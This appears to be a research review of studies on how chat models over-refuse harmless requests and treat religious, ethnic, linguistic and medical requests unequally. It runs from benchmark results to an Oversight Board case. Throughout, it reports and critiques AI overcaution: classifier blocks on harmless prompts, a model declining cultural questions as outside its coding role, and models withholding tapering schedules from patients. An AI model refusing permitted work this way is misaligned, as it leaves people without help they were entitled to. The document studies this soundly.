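Researchers can measure refusals directly by sending requests to a chat model and counting how many it refuses. Most of these tests measure how often models refuse harmless requests overall. Fewer compare refusal rates across groups, and several of those use harmful requests, which a model should refuse, so their results are easy to misread.

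### How over-refusal tests are built

Röttger and colleagues, who had earlier built HateCheck, tested chat models in a similar way in *XSTest* (2023). They wrote safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and checked whether models answered them. They concluded that the models of the time were over-sensitive to particular words. One configuration of Meta's Llama 2 responded that a question about how to blow up a balloon was not meaningful.

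Newer models do much better on such questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between the models it tested. But it reports many blocks in a wider pool of 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks, 5,914 of them labelled harmless. A classifier that screens requests before they reach Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 blocked 517 of the harmless prompts, or 8.7%. Across the whole pool, half of Opus 5's refusals came from the classifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 comparable blocks, and two Gemini models had 38 and 19. Training a model to judge requests better won't prevent these refusals, because the blocked requests never reach the model.

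Refusal rates can also vary widely by subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 42% of the time. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 12 benign prompts, each sent five times. Still, they are much higher than the models' good results on general over-refusal tests would suggest. Refusal rates also varied with framing. Amazon's Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the full set of prompts in their original form and 87% under one alternative framing.

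An overall score can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmless prompts, ten of them about slaughtering an animal at home for Eid. A model that refuses only those ten gets an over-refusal rate of 1%, which looks excellent. Scoring the ten prompts separately would expose the problem, but ten prompts are too few to measure a modest gap.

### Requests to demean a group

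Khorramrouz and Levy, whose templates asked for demeaning text about 41 groups, did report results by group. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all now superseded. These groups had the highest and lowest refusal rates across the models:

| | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
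| Religion | Jews | Taoists |

Muslims were close behind Jews in every model. Among sexual orientations, models complied most often with requests about heterosexual people. The main exception was GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference by gender.

Refusal was always the right answer on this test, so a low refusal rate means the group got less protection. The models mostly protected marginalized groups more than majorities. Taoists were an exception, getting less protection even though they are a small minority in the countries where the models' developers are based. This may be because models learn to protect the groups whose persecution people discuss most in English, and English speakers discuss hostility to Taoists much less than antisemitism.

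Khorramrouz and Levy ran each prompt only once, but they used enough templates that this matters little. Their automated labels were reliable for refusals (an F1 score of 98%) but poor at distinguishing plain compliance from compliance with a disclaimer (F1 scores of about 54% and 56%). The refusal rates are therefore much more trustworthy than the rates for the other two categories.

Models that work with images also refuse unevenly. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models to describe people in photographs. Four almost never refused. Qwen2-VL refused for 51% of Asian people and 35% to 41% of people in other groups, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 65% of Asian people, 58% of White people and 49% of Middle Eastern people. A model may have good reason not to judge people by appearance, but that reason applies equally to every group. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked models to transform pictures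 of people. They refused requests that used "gay" more often than requests that used "straight", and requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those involving Black or White ones. Making someone in a photo "look gay" almost has to rely on a stereotype, so many of these refusals may have been correct.

### Requests to soften hateful text

If models are especially cautious with insults against some groups, they might also refuse legitimate work that involves those insults. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) tested one such task in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asking nine models to remove the toxicity from toxic posts while preserving their meaning. A forum moderator might want this, as might someone who wants to understand a hostile message without reading the abuse.

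The models refused between 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Im and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal even if it completed the task but added moral advice. They then divided each category's share of the refused texts by its share of all the texts, so a ratio above 1 means the models refused that category more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for texts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. It was between 1.16 and 1.30 for race and sexual orientation, and lowest for gender and sex, at 0.81. So the models refused texts about nationality roughly twice as often as texts about gender and sex.

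This looks like a downside of the extra protection that Khorramrouz and Levy found. Chat models are more likely to refuse a Muslim who runs a community forum and wants help cleaning up anti-Muslim posts than someone who wants help cleaning up sexist ones.

But it isn't clear that all the refusals were wrong. If a post rudely demands that a country expel its Muslims, a polite version with the same meaning still demands their expulsion. Many filters would miss the polite version, and the person asking for it might have written the original post. Sexist posts may more often contain an insult that a model can remove without leaving a hateful claim. If so, models would have better grounds for refusing texts about religion and nationality. The study doesn't test this, but one result is consistent with it. In HateXplain, the dataset with the most group names and the highest refusal rates, only about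 20% of the refused texts contained swear words.

For almost every model, the refused texts also had higher toxicity scores than average, and the ratios don't adjust for this. If the posts about nationality were more toxic, that alone could raise their ratio. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, labeled both the refusals and the categories. Its refusal labels agreed only moderately well with those of two human annotators (kappa of about 0.7, compared with 0.88 between the humans).

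Im and colleagues repeated the test in five other languages with five of the smaller models. Political ideology was over-represented among refusals in all five languages, while race and ethnicity had the highest ratio in German. Refusal rates ranged from 0.44% for GPT-4o mini in Chinese to over 40% for Gemma 2 9B in Spanish. The posts came from a different dataset in each language, so these differences may be due more to the posts than to the languages.

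### Unfinished sentences in English and Swahili

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, combined 50 unfinished sentences with descriptions of people, producing prompts such as "A refugee tends to...". They sent GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 prompts in English and the same 4,900 in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

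Of the 169 refusals, 104 involved race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these are almost certainly shares of the 169 refusals. Each description appeared in 50 sentences, so a true refusal rate would have to be a multiple of 2%, whereas 30, 20 and 15 refusals out of 169 give exactly the published figures. If that is right, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the English sentences about a Black person, 40% of those about an Asian person and 30% of those about a Jewish person, which are much higher rates than the paper reports.

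Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the sentences are neutral and nobody is trying to provoke the model. The term is fair in that every sentence can be completed harmlessly, but "A Black person tends to..." invites a generalization about Black people, and GPT-5.2 often made one. Stereotypes appeared in 39% of its completions about race in English and 51% in Swahili.

The refusals probably explain most of why GPT-5.2 stereotyped people more often in Swahili than in English. The published statistics imply 600 prompts about race in each language, including refusals, which were presumably counted as free of stereotypes. If all 104 English refusals were among those prompts, excluding them would raise the English rate to about 47% and shrink the gap from 12 points to roughly 4. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have stereotyped people almost as often in English as in Swahili when it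 answered. It also refused more prompts about Black people in English.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that particular English words triggered the refusals, and that safety training in English didn't carry over. This is plausible, but the Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found errors throughout. For example, the translation used a made-up word for "Sikh" and rendered "mixed-race" literally. A model might react less strongly to a garbled description of a group than to the word Swahili speakers use.

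### Harmful requests in Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, using a native speaker's translations. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, hate speech, malware and self-harm. Dahir later added 50 harmless requests in Somali. The table gives the results in percent.

| | Harmful, English: refused | Harmful, Somali: refused | Harmful, Somali: complied | Harmful, Somali: unclear | Harmless, Somali: refused | Harmless, Somali: helpful answer |
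|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 12 | 0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 34 | 2 |

All four models refused far less often in Somali, which is again a failure of protection. But they gave little usable harmful advice, because most of the Somali answers were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Dahir reread the 30 answers that counted as compliance and found only nine coherent passages, all from Gemma. Aya complied with 17 harmful requests in English and fewer in Somali.

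The results for harmless requests show that Somali speakers gained nothing in exchange. Gemma answered about a third of these requests helpfully, and the other models answered almost none helpfully. If a Somali speaker asks how to slaughter a goat for Eid, an incoherent answer is no more useful than a refusal.

Aya had the strangest results, refusing 34% of the harmless requests and only 5% of the harmful ones. The labelling may explain some of this, since Dahir labelled the harmless set by hand and a Claude model labelled most of the harmful set. Somali is also not one of the 23 languages that Aya officially supports. Even so, Aya's refusals in Somali seem to have had little to do with risk. Dahir didn't run the harmless requests in English, so the study can't show whether these models over-refuse Somali speakers more than English speakers. The results are also weak evidence about large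 commercial models, which generally handle smaller languages better.

### Why translated English tests miss local triggers

Even a perfect translation can make a bad test. The question about killing a computer process works in English because "kill" usually refers to violence. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSSBench* that the Chinese translation of such a phrase may read as technical language. A model that answers it then hasn't shown that it can see past an alarming word, because the translation doesn't contain one.

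Translation also leaves out topics and phrasings that trigger refusals in the other language. Zhou and colleagues mention indirect discussion of politics and the euphemisms that Chinese speakers developed to get around online censorship, which an English test is unlikely to include. To fill the gap, they had Google's Gemini 3 rewrite translated XSTest prompts and suggest new ones specific to China, then checked the results by hand to produce 250 borderline prompts. This is better than translation, but the choice of what counts as sensitive in China still depends partly on Gemini.

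*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) relied more on people. Native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries chose 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them, in both English and a local language. The researchers then tested 20 guard models and general-purpose models used as guards. At separating safe from unsafe prompts, the systems scored on average about 6 points lower in the local language than in English, on a 100-point scale (the area under the precision-recall curve). They did worst in Tamil and Burmese.

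The systems did much worse on a second set of prompts, which asked for content encouraging people to break local norms. Llama Guard 4, for example, scored 95 on the first set in English and 46 on the second. Part of this drop is an artifact, because this measure, like F1, falls when unsafe prompts are rarer. They were rarer in the second set because annotators disagreed about many prompts, and Tasawong and colleagues counted disputed prompts as safe. Criticism of Thailand's royal family was one of the disputed subjects. The comparison between English and local languages is more reliable, since it uses the same prompts.

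Some local problems involve neither a harmful request nor a refusal. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hides a local taboo in an otherwise ordinary request and checks whether the model's answer takes it into account. For example, a model might recommend chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where people associate them with death. A translated safety test would miss this mistake because nothing in the request is dangerous, and an over-refusal test would count the answer as a success.

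Choi and colleagues also found Dahir's problem on a larger scale. Among 27 models developed for particular countries, those that gave the fewest harmful answers tended to give the most irrelevant or incoherent ones, so a low rate of harmful answers can mean that a model didn't understand the question.

These benchmarks mostly define a culture by nationality, and none was designed to measure how models treat minorities within a country. A test of Thai norms will tend to reflect the Buddhist majority and may contain little about Malay Muslims in the south. The Southeast Asian benchmark is a partial exception because it represents Singapore with Tamil, a minority language there. A model could do well on every national test and still refuse requests about each country's minorities more often.

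### A refusal that had nothing to do with harm

Models can also decline cultural questions for reasons unrelated to safety. Liang and colleagues gave 21 models 5,671 statements containing mistakes about social norms and asked whether each was accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to judge 1,166 of them, or 20.5%. It typically replied that it was designed for software development and suggested asking an anthropologist. None of the other 20 models avoided judging more than 0.9% of the statements.

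Haiku avoided a judgement on 10% of the statements that presented a local custom as a rule for all of humanity, 22% of those that presented a universal norm as belonging to one culture, and 29% of those that assigned a custom to the wrong country. Statements of the last two kinds generally name a country or culture, so Haiku may have been more likely to treat them as outside a programmer's job. Whatever the reason, someone asking about a named people's customs would have been turned away more often.

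Liang and colleagues attribute the refusals to Haiku's training, but the cause may instead be hidden instructions, in the software used to reach the model, that identified it as a coding assistant. Rerunning the statements under known settings would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the refusals distorted the safety results. Haiku had the lowest rate of harmful answers of any model, at 25%, largely because it declined so many questions, so Liang and colleagues rightly left it out of their ranking.

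### Varying who is asking

The experiments described so far varied the topic or language of a request. A model might also treat the same request differently depending on who seems to be making it. Khorramrouz and Levy cite two 2024 studies of this, by Li, Chen and Saphra and by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara. According to the second study's title, models' poor performance "disproportionately impacts vulnerable users".

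In more recent work, researchers mostly tell the model to play a person from a given group instead. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models took on one of 15 identities and did harmless tasks such as rating how polite or offensive a text was. They refused about 15% of the time on average, much more often than without an identity. When the identity was "black", some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. But several Llama models and Gemma 2 refused often for both "black" and "white" identities, which suggests they were reacting to any mention of race rather than to one in particular.

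*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports larger gaps in refusal rates from a survey about the stigma of abortion, which models filled in as 627 invented people. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. It refused at least once in three attempts for 61% of the people who hadn't finished high school and 4% of those with some college education. The rate was 8% for White people and 75% for those whose race was listed as "Other". The people it refused most were young, religious, less educated and non-White. These traits probably overlapped, so we can't tell from the separate percentages which of them mattered.

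Neither study shows that a model would refuse to answer a real Black user or a real user without a diploma. A model asked to speak as a member of a group may refuse because it risks caricature, a risk it does not run when answering a member of that group. A more direct test would ask a harmless question, such as how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and vary only whether the writer mentions being Muslim, Christian or neither.

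### From refusals to warnings

Counting refusals may miss most of the unequal treatment in newer models. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six commercial models about 200 books that people had tried to get restricted in American schools or libraries, and 200 comparable books with no record of such a challenge. About a quarter of the challenged books had LGBTQ themes. The researchers used 17 prompts and got 40,800 answers, of which only 30 (0.07%) were refusals.

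The models did give more warnings about the challenged books. Phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 45% of answers about them and 33% of answers about the others. Yu and colleagues see this as a shift from refusing to warning, but their data come from February 2026 alone, so they can't show how models behaved before. The near absence of refusals also may not extend to requests for slaughter instructions, because discussing a published novel is a milder request.

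The size of the gap depended heavily on the prompt. Warnings were only 2.7 points more common for challenged books when the prompt asked for a summary of the book. The gap was 13.5 points when a parent asked whether a 14-year-old should read the book, and 19 points when the prompt asked for a library catalog note on why people had challenged it. That last figure is misleading because an accurate note on a book challenged for being explicit has to mention this, and the keyword search would count the word "explicit" as a warning. The published results are also slightly inconsistent, since the gaps for the 17 prompts average about 9 points but the overall gap is given as 11. The four most neutral prompts, with gaps of about 3 to 6 points, probably best reflect what an ordinary reader would encounter.

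Yu and colleagues also argue that models exaggerate how much sex the challenged books contain, but their figures don't support this. Sexual content is mentioned in 87.5% of the answers about the challenged books and is present in about 65% of those books. For the other books, the figures are 44.5% and about 5%, so the answers understate the difference between the two sets. The search counts every mention, presumably including assurances that a book has no sexual content.

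Some of the extra warnings are surely reasonable, since 40% of the challenged books were on the list for sexual content. The study doesn't report warning rates for the LGBTQ books separately, so it can't show whether models treat a gay theme in itself as a reason for caution. A good test would compare warnings for *And Tango Makes Three*, a challenged picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick, with warnings for a picture book about a male and a female penguin who do the same.

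## Tests on religion and traditional medicine: refusal, omission and unsafe advice

A man who takes insulin for type 2 diabetes asks a chat model how to fast safely during Ramadan, when observant Muslims neither eat nor drink from dawn to sunset. The model could refuse. It could tell him not to fast and offer general advice about diabetes. It could explain when to check his blood sugar but leave out that Islamic law excuses people whom fasting would harm. Or it could confidently give him false information about his insulin or his religion. Only the first is a refusal, and in recent tests on religion and medicine, refusals are rare unless researchers provoke them.

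The obvious comparison is with a question from a man with the same condition who wants to go sixteen hours a day without food to lose weight, though the match is imperfect because he can drink water. None of the studies below makes this comparison, or a similar one for herbal remedies, animal sacrifice, circumcision, or ceremonial use of peyote or ayahuasca. The studies measure how often models leave religion out, how well the models know a tradition, and how good their medical answers are, so their evidence on unequal refusal is indirect.

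### Advice that leaves religion out

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models bring up religion when people ask for everyday advice. Its 150 questions, such as how to practice forgiveness or save a marriage after infidelity, don't mention religion. Each of 27 models answered every question once, and another model checked the answers for any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. A single mention earned full marks. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

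The researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans. Each read ten questions from a pool of 343 and rated whether they would expect an answer to mention religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The ratings averaged around 3, or "maybe", and participants who were more religious gave higher ratings. Models were only slightly more likely to mention religion on the questions where people expected it more (a correlation of 0.257).

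This gap is less striking than it looks. Wingate and colleagues built the benchmark from the 150 questions on which people and models differed most, which partly explains the low score of 0.084. The survey also asked about conversations "between two ordinary people", and someone who expects a friend to mention God might not want a chatbot to do so.

The scoring may also have been stricter than the researchers intended. They present GPT-5.4's answer to a user who regrets past mistakes as an example with no religious content, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. In another example, GPT-5.4 answered "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and the evidence for it. The researchers fault this answer for leaving out creation narratives, but many religious people would probably find it perfectly good.

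Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as a subject for philosophy and neglect it as a source of practical help. Their paper is inconsistent on this point, since one passage lists grief among the themes where models mention religion most and another lists it among those where they mention it least.

For the question of minorities, the bigger problem is that the benchmark gives the same credit for mentioning a pastor as for mentioning an imam. A model that recommended church to everyone would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore shows that models often leave out religion in general, which in the United States mostly means the majority's religion. To show that minority traditions are left out more often, the researchers would need to report results by tradition or vary the religion that the user mentions. They list a test with users who are known to be religious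 as future work.

A 2024 study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found unequal refusals in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, with spikes for Judaism and Islam. Those models are now old, and the study examined stereotypes rather than requests for help with religious practice.

### Wrong rulings and "I don't know"

When a question names a tradition, a model can't reasonably leave it out, but it may still get it wrong. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 questions in English and Arabic on subjects such as prayer, fasting and marriage. They prepared a reference answer to each question from each of the four main Sunni schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali). They tested six models, all now superseded. The most accurate, GPT-4o, gave fully correct answers 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic.

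In English, it was right on 56% of questions about Hanafi rulings and 37% of those about Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect the gap arises because more Hanafi material is available online. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 50% on Hanafi rulings and 34% on Maliki ones, although they write that it showed no such disparity. The reference answers may contribute to the gap, since the team knew the Hanafi school best and used that knowledge to correct several entries. A Muslim in Morocco, where the Maliki school predominates, may get an answer that sounds authoritative but doesn't match the school's teaching. That answer would pass a test that only checks for a mention of religion.

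Atif and colleagues also tested whether models abstain when they should. They gave three models a tenth of the questions with a prompt that told them to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened jail for mistakes. Gemini abstained 90% of the time in Arabic and 20% in English. GPT-4o never abstained in English, although about 45% of its answers were wrong.

Gemini's abstention in Arabic looks more like caution than lack of knowledge. Without the threat, 23% of its Arabic answers were entirely wrong, compared with 16% of its English ones. That 7-point gap can hardly explain a 70-point gap in abstention. More than three-quarters of its Arabic answers were at least partly right without the threat, so it probably abstained on many questions it could have answered at least in part.

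Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, abstained less often in English when the warning was sterner. Its abstention rate fell from 25% to 4%, while 54% of its answers were wrong. These percentages are rough, because each comes from only 48 prompts (12 questions for each of four schools). Ordinary users don't threaten chatbots with jail, so the results can't show how often Muslims' questions go unanswered. They do show that a model's answer rate can be a poor indicator of its accuracy.

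In a broader test, models rarely abstained even when they were often wrong. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 718 questions based on 38 legal texts from seven schools. The best model was right 68% of the time and made things up 21% of the time. Some models were right on fewer than half the questions but abstained on fewer than 1%.

Six of the nine models also accepted the false assumption in more than 40% of the questions that contained one. The worst did so in 44 of 51 (86%). One such question was what happens if three male witnesses attend a marriage, based on the false premise that it is valid only with four. A model that accepts this premise could tell a couple that they aren't married.

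Error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. Elmahjub and colleagues favored texts that are hard to find online, and 267 of their questions ask whether a particular book discusses a particular concept and, if so, on what page, which few people would ask a chatbot. Still, a low refusal rate isn't reassuring, because if a model invents a ruling that the man with diabetes must fast, he is worse off than if it had said "I don't know".

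Some religious authorities would prefer that chatbots refuse requests for fatwas (religious rulings). According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organization, prohibits chatbots from issuing them. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot uses only rulings that scholars have already checked, and connects the user to a live scholar when those rulings don't cover a question. A model is therefore not necessarily suppressing Islam when it explains where the schools of Islamic law differ and sends the user to a scholar for a personal ruling.

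### Tibetan medicine and its substitutes

With traditional medicine, researchers can check not only whether a tradition is missing from an answer but also what has replaced it. Tibetan medicine explains illness as an imbalance among three humors and treats it with diet, daily habits, medicines and external therapies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TreeProbe*, tested six models on 3,289 multiple-choice questions about it, written in Tibetan. Each question has four options:

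- the answer given in Tibetan medical texts
- a wrong answer that uses Tibetan medical terms
- an answer from a doctor of traditional Chinese medicine
- an answer from a biomedical doctor

The best model, Qwen3.5, chose the Tibetan answer 61% of the time, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so 41% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' errors drift systematically towards outside medical systems, but their main measure gives little evidence of this. It is the logarithm of the ratio of outside errors to Tibetan ones, and they count any value above zero as drift. Two of the three wrong options come from outside, so a model that chose among them at random would score about 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms). Claude had the highest score, 0.91, which means about 71% of its errors went to the outside options, compared with 67% by chance. Other scores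 were as low as about 0.5, which is below chance.

A second experiment is more convincing. It took treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly and replaced the options with three answers, each correct within its own medical system. The question still described the patient in Tibetan medical terms, so a model able to identify the Tibetan answer should have chosen it again. Four models chose it 72% to 85% of the time, Claude about 58% and DeepSeek 50%.

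Lucky guesses in the first round explain some of this switching. Claude did so poorly on these topics that guessing alone could have lowered its figure to roughly 70%. The remaining 12 percentage points or so seem to reflect a real tendency to favour other systems. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek. When the researchers replaced the Chinese-medicine option with one that is wrong even in Chinese medicine, DeepSeek still chose that option 40.5% of the time and the correct Tibetan answer only 24% of the time.

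An answer counts as "correct" here if it is faithful to Tibetan texts, whether or not the treatment works, and in some cases the biomedical answer might do the patient more good. A model's weak Tibetan could also cause errors that look like weak knowledge of Tibetan medicine, so the researchers suggest repeating the test in Chinese and English to separate the two. The benchmark also can't show whether models refuse such questions, because Zhang and colleagues removed the items most likely to be refused, those that readers might mistake for medical advice or that might encourage risky treatment.

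### Few refusals, many poor answers

Refusals are also rare in general medicine, even in languages that models handle badly. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in English and eight other languages, and counted refusals among 400 open-ended answers per language. Physicians and other medical experts checked the translations. GPT-4o refused 2% of the time in Zulu (eight answers), 1.5% in Swahili and never in English. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 refused twice in 3,600 answers across the nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

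Quality varied much more. Across ten models, a judge model scored 10% of the English answers below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% of the Swahili answers and 60% of the Zulu ones. Incorrect terminology was the most common problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash still performed well in the lower-resource languages, so the drop in quality mainly affected people using open or specialized medical models. However, the questions are about medicine in general, and a Zulu speaker asking about a traditional healer's remedy might get a different response.

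A 2026 audit in *BMJ Open*, led by Nicholas Tiller, came closer to covering alternative remedies. The team asked each of five popular chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots refused only 2 of the 250 requests. Both refusals came from Meta AI, one on anabolic steroids and the other on non-traditional cancer therapies.

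Experts rated 49.6% of the responses problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic. Open-ended questions, which are closer to how people ask for advice, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic responses. The chatbots did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition. That is worrying for questions about fasting and medicinal foods, which are probably more like nutrition questions than vaccine questions.

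The team wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Companies have also since replaced these models. Even so, the chatbots of early 2025 gave bad answers far more often than they refused. One refusal about cancer therapies provides almost no evidence about whether chatbots treat traditional medicine unfairly.

### When a doctor gets more than a patient

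A model can also leave out the one thing a user asked for while answering everything else. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 22 pairs of requests in which a patient and a doctor describe much the same clinical problem. In one pair, the patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, and stopping it suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away and only ten days of pills remain, so the patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose.

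Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded attempts, though each time it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested where to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times and added that ten days was too short for a safe taper.

The size of the overall gap depends on which model does the scoring. Gringras rated the potential harm of each answer's omissions from 0 to 4. With Opus as the scorer, omissions were on average 0.38 points worse for patients than for doctors across five models. With Gemini 3 Flash, which was not one of the models tested, the gap was 0.22. The gap for Opus fell from 0.65 to 0.06, while Llama 4's was 0.83. The evidence that Opus withholds much from patients therefore depends heavily on its own scoring.

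The scorers disagreed partly because they treated referrals differently. Under the rubric that Gemini used, an answer can't score worse than 1 if it offers at least one workable next step, and sending someone to an emergency department counts as one. Two physicians using the same rubric broadly agreed with Gemini. A referral helps a patient with a hospital nearby but is much less useful to someone who can't afford the visit or lives a day's travel away.

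A checklist of recommended actions gives better evidence that caution is involved. Gringras marked in advance which actions a model's safety training would probably discourage, such as giving a taper schedule. Models gave patients 69% of these actions and doctors 82%. For the other actions, the figures were 71% and 73%. If models were simply vaguer with patients, there should have been a similar gap for both kinds of action. Llama 4 did badly with both audiences, which looks more like ignorance than caution. Opus graded the checklist too, but a general tendency to mark answers to patients harshly would not explain why the gap was mostly in the discouraged actions.

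These comparisons don't isolate the effect of stating a profession, because the paired requests also differ in wording and clinical detail. A doctor's request also implies that someone qualified will supervise the patient, which is a legitimate reason for a fuller answer.

IatroBench also shows how counting refusals automatically can mislead. GPT-5.2 returned blank answers to 73 of 220 doctors' requests and to none of the patients'. Nearly all the blank answers had used up the maximum permitted length, so the cause is most likely technical. An auditor who counted them as refusals would have concluded that GPT-5.2 discriminates against doctors.

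The same design would suit traditional practices. A researcher could ask the same question about a herb while posing as a pharmacist, a herbalist and someone whose grandmother used it. Peyote would be an especially interesting case because US law allows members of recognized tribes to use it in ceremonies and bans it for most other people. A model can't check whether a user belongs to a tribe or is a psychiatrist. If it answers the psychiatrist but not the tribal member, it gives more weight to a professional credential than to a religious one.

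### Folk remedies and medical risk

Suppose a woman who has just given birth asks how to make the soup her grandmother served to new mothers. It contains dong quai, a root used in Chinese medicine. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and dong quai may strengthen its effect and cause bleeding. A refusal would deny her the recipe and probably a warning about the interaction. A recipe for plain chicken soup would be safe but wouldn't be the traditional soup she asked for, and the full recipe without a warning could put her in hospital.

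Public health is one reason for chatbots to be cautious about herbal remedies. A model can't check a herb's strength or whether its label is accurate, and a user may not think to mention taking warfarin. The model's information about the remedy may also be poor. If it confuses Tibetan treatments with Chinese ones, nobody should rely on it for a dose. Popular chatbots answer so many people that even a low rate of dangerous advice would injure some of them. People with serious illnesses may also try a remedy instead of a treatment that works.

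Giving people more information may not help them much, either. Gringras cites a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used chat models for medical advice did no better than a control group. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when tested alone, so the problem evidently arose in the exchange between user and model.

However, Gringras points out that a medical need remains when a model declines to engage with it. The woman can get the recipe from an aunt, who is much less likely to know about warfarin, so the warning is the most valuable thing the model can offer. Advice to see a doctor also assumes that one is available. Zhang and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's finding that more than half the world's population lacks adequate access to essential health services, and describe traditional medicine as a critical source of everyday care for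 many underserved people.

A refusal protects people who then give up the remedy and get medical care, but those who use it anyway do so without the warning. None of the studies above tracked what users did after a refusal. Someone who saw a herb in a video may well drop the idea, while someone whose family has used it for generations probably won't. If so, refusing does less good, and more harm, for traditional remedies than for health fads.

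A model's ignorance also justifies withholding some things more than others. Models know the ordinary medical literature fairly well, and it covers interactions with common drugs but may not give the right dose of a Tibetan compound. A model can therefore say that it doesn't know the dose and still warn about the interaction. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that a system should tell users what to do about a limitation, not just state that one exists. For the soup, that would mean giving the recipe without the root and telling her to ask the clinic that manages her warfarin before adding it.

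The same approach works for the man who wants to fast. In one IatroBench scenario where caution is the right answer, someone asks for a specific insulin dose but leaves out some of the information needed to calculate it. A model should likewise not invent a dose for Ramadan. It can still tell him the signs of low blood sugar and when to break the fast. It can also tell him that his religion makes allowance for illness and that he should plan his doses with a clinic before the month begins.

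Caution is much easier to justify when a remedy is dangerous or would replace effective treatment. If someone plans to treat a curable cancer with herbs alone, the model's answer should include a clear warning that this could kill them, even if they find the warning disrespectful. Ayahuasca can interact dangerously with some antidepressants, which is a good reason for a model not to help someone brew it at home. But the model should still discuss ayahuasca, because a person who has already decided to attend a ceremony needs to know about the interaction, and a blanket refusal would leave that out.

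## Records from deployed platforms: indigenous art and dress, Arabic words and queer speech

Suppose the man who filmed the Eid slaughter posts his video on Instagram and Instagram removes it. He can appeal to Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. If Meta turns him down, he can appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions. The Board takes very few appeals. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations. For each case it takes, the Board questions Meta and publishes what it learns about who or what removed the post, and under which rule. Outsiders who test a system by sending it text seldom learn this.

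### A wampum belt removed as hate speech

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt on Facebook. Wampum belts are a traditional art form, woven from shells and used to record stories and agreements. This one was about the unmarked graves discovered that year at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, British Columbia. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quotes the army officer who founded the first federal Indian boarding school in the United States. The artist explained each image and wrote that the belt's only purpose was to raise awareness.

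Facebook's hate speech rule banned violent speech targeting people for their race or ethnicity, but it let people quote hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness if they made their intention clear. Meta later agreed that the post fell under this exception, according to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision (2021).

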